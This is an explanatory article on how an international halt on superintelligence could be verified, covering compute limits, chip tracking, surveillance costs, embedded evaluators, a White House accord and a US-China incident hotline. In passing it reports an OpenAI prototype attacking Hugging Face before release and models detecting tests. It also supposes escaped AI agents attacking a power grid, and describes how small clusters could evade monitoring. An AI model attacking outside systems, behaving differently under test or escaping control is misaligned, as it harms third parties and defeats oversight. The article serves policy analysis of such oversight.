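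Nobody has built a system that can verify whether a country has slowed its AI development. So far there are only a few evaluators inside AI companies, a voluntary accord and a planned hotline between the United States and China.

### Two training limits and a limit on chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from November 2025, is one of the most detailed plans. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The halt would end once conditions were safe enough, for instance after alignment researchers had built a record of success over several years. Peter Barnett, one of the treaty's four authors, argues that governments may lose the ability to intervene.

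The draft counts compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, which are easier to measure than danger. It sets three limits:

| Limit | What it applies to | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | A training run | Banned above this |
| 10²² FLOP | A training run | Needs approval and monitoring above this |
| 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent | A group of connected chips (a cluster) | Allowed only in a monitored facility above this |

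The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The ban would start at a fairly low level of training compute. Two open-weight models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could keep using both, but nobody could train another model on that scale.

A cluster of exactly 16 chips would need no monitoring, so it matters how long its owner would take to break the training limits in secret:

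time = C / (n × s × u)

C is the number of operations in the training run, n is the number of chips, s is how many operations a chip can do each second, and u is the share of that speed developers achieve in practice. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training. If developers achieve half of that, 16 chips do 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. They would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years, and 10²² FLOP in about two weeks. A less precise number format would roughly halve both times.

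The limit on chips therefore does much more to enforce the ban than to enforce the approval rule, because the owner of one small cluster could skip the approval and finish a run before anyone noticed. The approval rule would also apply to many more people. At $2.50 per chip-hour, a run of 10²² FLOP costs about $14,000, which a university group could afford, while a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $1.4 million.

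Someone could also break the ban by linking several small clusters over the internet, a method called distributed training. Sixteen clusters, with about $8 million worth of chips in total, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three months if linking them didn't slow them down. In practice it would slow them somewhat, because the chips have to exchange a lot of data, but researchers are improving the method.

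### How inspectors would find and check the chips

Very few factories make the most advanced AI chips, so governments could register each new chip as it leaves the factory. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a global register, a record of every later owner, and identity checks on buyers. They compare this system to taxation, in which a government sets the rules, collects most of the money before anyone can avoid paying, and audits people afterwards.

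Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Scher and colleagues propose finding them by combining sales records, compulsory reports, intelligence work and measurements of electricity use. Electricity use can expose a large secret data centre but not a small cluster. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 draw up to 70 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes. But 16 draw only about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric car charging at home.

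Smuggled chips may have no sales records, and governments may refuse to open military data centres to inspectors. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. Their draft therefore includes challenge inspections, which let either side demand to see a suspicious site.

It also relies on whistleblowers. Barnett points out that few people can advance frontier AI, so a government would struggle to recruit many of them for a secret project without their colleagues noticing. A whistleblower could reveal an unregistered data centre, but would have to be willing to take a risk that is much greater in some countries than in others.

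At a known data centre, inspectors would have to tell whether the chips were training a new model or running an old one. They would start with continuous physical access. Later, the rules might be built into the chips, which could, for example, stop after a set number of operations or when a licence expires. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that this hardware is not ready to use. If countries didn't trust the monitoring, Barnett suggests, they could show one another everything their chips were running. As a last resort, they could disconnect the chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, but then people couldn't use existing AI either.

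These checks are meant to catch secret violations. A country that openly refused to join would face export controls and sanctions, and the coalition might then use unspecified "other means" to disrupt its work. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States halted alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both halted but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, developers in other countries would probably catch up in a couple of years.

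### Why a fixed limit weakens

The compute needed to train a model of a given capability keeps falling. Scher and colleagues assume it falls by a factor of three each year, the slow end of Barnett's range. The table applies this rate to the unmonitored cluster of 16 chips. The last column shows how small the cluster would have to be for training to still take about four years, keeping the protection as strong as at the start.

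| Years of progress | FLOP needed to match a 10²⁴ model from the start | Time on 16 H100s | Cluster size for the same protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 4 years | 16 chips |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 16 months | 5 chips |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 5 months | 2 chips |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 8 weeks | Less than 1 chip |

At the fastest rate Barnett cites, a factor of 60 each year, the 16 chips would need only 24 days after one year.

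People can already download models stronger than one trained at the 10²⁴ limit, so a model at the limit is not necessarily dangerous. The limit fails when small clusters can train a dangerous model, and nobody knows how much compute that takes. If it took 1,000 times the limit, governments would have about six more years at the slower rate, but less than two at the faster one.

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A jump like that could give inspectors little warning. A limit on training would also not cover gains from using more compute when a model runs.

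Regulators could lower the limits as methods improved. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel do this using broad ability tests. If a new model matched an older one's scores with a third of the compute, the panel could cut the limit to a third. This would keep the written rule up to date, but each cut would extend it to more computers, including smaller ones.

A fixed limit on compute would by itself only slow progress, because the best permitted model would still improve each year as if its developers had tripled their compute. Scher and colleagues want a halt, so they would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or helps people evade the monitoring. They would exempt narrow uses such as self-driving cars.

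### Would enforcement need a surveillance state?

Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, thinks it would. At the DealBook Summit in New York on 18 November, he objected to Hendrycks's proposed pause, saying that enforcing a ban on training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state", Constantin reports. The objection can be spelled out like this:

1. A training ban works only if governments can detect forbidden training wherever it happens.
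2. As training gets cheaper, people will be able to do it on ordinary computers.
3. Governments can detect training on ordinary computers only by watching what people do with them.

Therefore, a lasting training ban requires mass surveillance.

Hodak's objection is weak for the first few years of a ban on the largest training runs, because no ordinary computer could carry one out. A home graphics card that works at a tenth of the speed of an H100 would need more than 600 years to do 10²⁴ operations, even if it had enough memory. But if the compute needed to train an equally capable model fell by a factor of three each year, then after six years the same card could train one in less than a year. The objection therefore becomes stronger the longer a ban lasts.

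The checks also differ in whom they affect:

| Check | Who it affects at first | Who it could affect once training is cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and checks on buyers | Chipmakers, cloud companies, large buyers | Anyone who buys a powerful graphics card |
| Reports, electricity data and inspections | Data-centre owners, possibly their customers | People with small clusters in offices or homes |
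| Limits built into chips | Data-centre owners | Owners of ordinary computers |
| Interviews and intelligence work on research | Thousands or tens of thousands of researchers | Students and hobbyists as well |
| Searches of internet traffic for distributed training | Nobody, if small clusters can't work together well | Potentially every internet user |

Data-centre inspections can affect ordinary people's privacy from the start, because the chips that run a chatbot process its users' questions. An inspector with full visibility might see a patient asking about a diagnosis. Inspectors could avoid this by only counting operations or confirming which model was running. A treaty would have to require one of these less revealing methods, because governments might prefer to see more.

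Researchers would also lose privacy from the start. Scher and colleagues want to use non-invasive methods, but they list intelligence gathering alongside interviews and whistleblower programmes. Barnett mentions tracking researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work. The tens of thousands of researchers are a tiny share of the population, but an intelligence agency that watches a scientist also learns about the scientist's friends and colleagues.

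Internet monitoring would affect far more people. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for patterns of data transfer that might indicate distributed training, though he thinks skilled developers could disguise them. Providers could do this without reading messages, but they would still see which computers were in contact and when. Barnett also mentions a less intrusive measure, limiting how much memory an unmonitored cluster may have.

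If governments leave AI research alone, training will need less computing power and they will have to monitor smaller computers. The alternative is to restrict research, which means monitoring researchers. Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need some limits on research. A pause of a few months could avoid both kinds of surveillance, but Scher and colleagues think even five years might be too short to make superintelligence safe.

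### How Scher and colleagues answer the objection

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse centralised chips, monitored training and lists of researchers. They mainly argue in reply that continuing on the current path is more dangerous. They expect a private company to build superintelligence with little public oversight, which would leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made.

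That comparison is persuasive only to someone who expects superintelligence fairly soon and thinks a treaty could prevent it. Someone who doubts either would be accepting new surveillance for very little benefit. A government could also abuse its new monitoring powers and then build superintelligence anyway, so people would suffer both harms.

They also point out that the US government already inspects nuclear facilities, controls exports, restricts the publication of nuclear research and conducts extensive surveillance, including of Americans. Because few people own a reactor, nuclear inspections are a helpful precedent for large data centres but a poor one for home computers. The existing surveillance of Americans shows that a government can do what Hodak fears.

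Scher and colleagues give a better reply when they explain the research ban. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and say it is "certainly not morally desirable to do so". The ban is supposed to keep training expensive enough that governments would have to monitor only some researchers instead of everyone. This works only as long as the ban does, and researchers might move to a country that ignores it.

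Finally, they propose safeguards such as narrow legal powers, transparency and joint control by several countries. A treaty could limit inspectors to collecting information about chips, require them to delete anything else, and end their powers unless legislatures renew them. Courts could enforce these terms in some countries. But China would be one of the two leading members, and its minister of state security puts the security of the country's political system first, so Chinese researchers could not count on the same protection.

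### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Companies have begun to let outsiders check them from within. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model are not enough. A model can do harm before its release, as OpenAI's prototype did when it attacked Hugging Face. Much also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of a model. A model may also detect that it is being tested. Apollo Research tests AI models for a living and wanted to become an embedded evaluator, but the Hugging Face attack supports its argument.

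In October, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, which helped investigate that attack, desks in its offices, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. It adds that some information, such as how much compute the company uses, is too sensitive to publish, so evaluators study it in private and publish their conclusions.

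METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers go faster. METR was allowed to disclose the removals and describe what was missing.

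The other was METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. So evaluators can publicly disagree with the company that hosts them, although readers can't check all the evidence themselves.

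METR's doubt also matters for the draft treaty, which is supposed to halt progress before AI can automate AI research. Once such a model exists, people can use it to find cheaper training methods, so governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. Scher and colleagues say this would take more invasive measures. Barnett describes two options: looking for forbidden tasks, such as work on biological weapons, or confirming that chips run only approved models. Looking for forbidden tasks would be much worse for privacy, because it might mean examining what users ask. If models are already close to automating AI research, governments may have only a short time in which they could enforce a limit without such measures.

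### OpenAI's narrower version

Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would give independent evaluators the same access as its employees. On 16 November the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the agreements do not meet Altman's promise, because OpenAI decides what each evaluator can see for each task. He hopes this first phase will lead to fuller access.

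Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of the agreements. Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them or their successors. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a form of post-training that rewards good results. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

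OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm, Apollo Research can say so, which warns readers that evidence is missing. But OpenAI can still keep an employee's account out of the report if no documents support it.

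Evaluators with broad access could confirm that a company had kept a promise to slow down. At Anthropic, for example, they could check whether the next pre-training run waited until January and whether staff observed the 14-day wait for new models. Evaluators with access to only one training run would find it harder to rule out a second run. Neither group can discover a secret project at a different company or count the chips in another country. A foreign government would also have little reason to trust the evaluators' conclusions if it couldn't see the evidence, particularly about compute, which a training limit restricts.

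These evaluators could also protect privacy by checking whether a company trained on private messages, but they don't do this now. OpenAI says its first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards. Giving evaluators employee-like access could put users' privacy at risk if it included their chats, so companies should exclude chats unless an assessment needs them.

### The White House Accord

The companies made a broader but looser promise on 29 September, when President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. He describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

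- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, and keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and makes sure that people fix the problems.

The accord created no legal duties but leaves room for laws later. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

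Outside auditors could verify that a company has the promised controls and that they work. They could not verify a slowdown, because the accord sets no pace or compute limit. It also has no penalty for a company that appoints a weak auditor. None of its four layers involves tracking chips, though Nvidia's signature might have been useful for a chip register. The layers also don't cover how companies use personal data, except where better security helps protect it.

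### A hotline between Washington and Beijing

During President Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due in November, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. This agreement is more modest than a treaty. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes announcements from both governments, which agree on these points. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that they also agreed to speed up work on communication in military crises. Amodei welcomed the AI incident channel.

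Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the United States and China should each be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident involving its own models. However, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements did not explain who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

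Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If escaped AI agents from an American company attacked a Chinese power grid, the US government could tell China that it had not ordered the attack and share what it knew about how to stop the agents. China would still have to decide whether to believe it. The channel gives neither government a right to inspect data centres, count chips or look at training records, so they can't use it to verify a limit on training. It has little effect on ordinary people's privacy, as long as the governments share details of the incident without sharing the data of the people affected.

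A government also can't warn another about an incident it hasn't heard of. OpenAI took at least 11 days to connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. If the target had been in China, a hotline would have been useless during that time unless Chinese investigators had traced the attack themselves and called first.
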